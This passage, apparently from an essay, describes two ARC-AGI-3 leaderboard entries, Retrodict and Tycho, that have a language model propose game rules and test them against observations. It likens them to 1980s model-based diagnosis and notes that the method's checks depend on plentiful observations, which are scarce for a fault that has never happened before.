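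The most ambitious designs let the learned system write rules and then test them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists two such entries for ARC-AGI-3. Retrodict records every frame of a game and acts on a rule proposed by its language model only if the rule accounts for every frame so far. Tycho writes a program that models the game, tries to prove the model wrong, and uses it to plan. Tycho's developers report a score of 100% at a cost of $2,986, but this was on the public games, which anyone can study in advance.

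Both work much like model-based diagnosis, except that these programs can propose a correction to the model and check it within seconds, whereas people in the 1980s had to correct the model of the device by hand. The check requires plenty of observations. A reactor crew could test a proposed explanation against the plant's recorded readings in the same way, but the records would contain very little about a fault that had never happened before.
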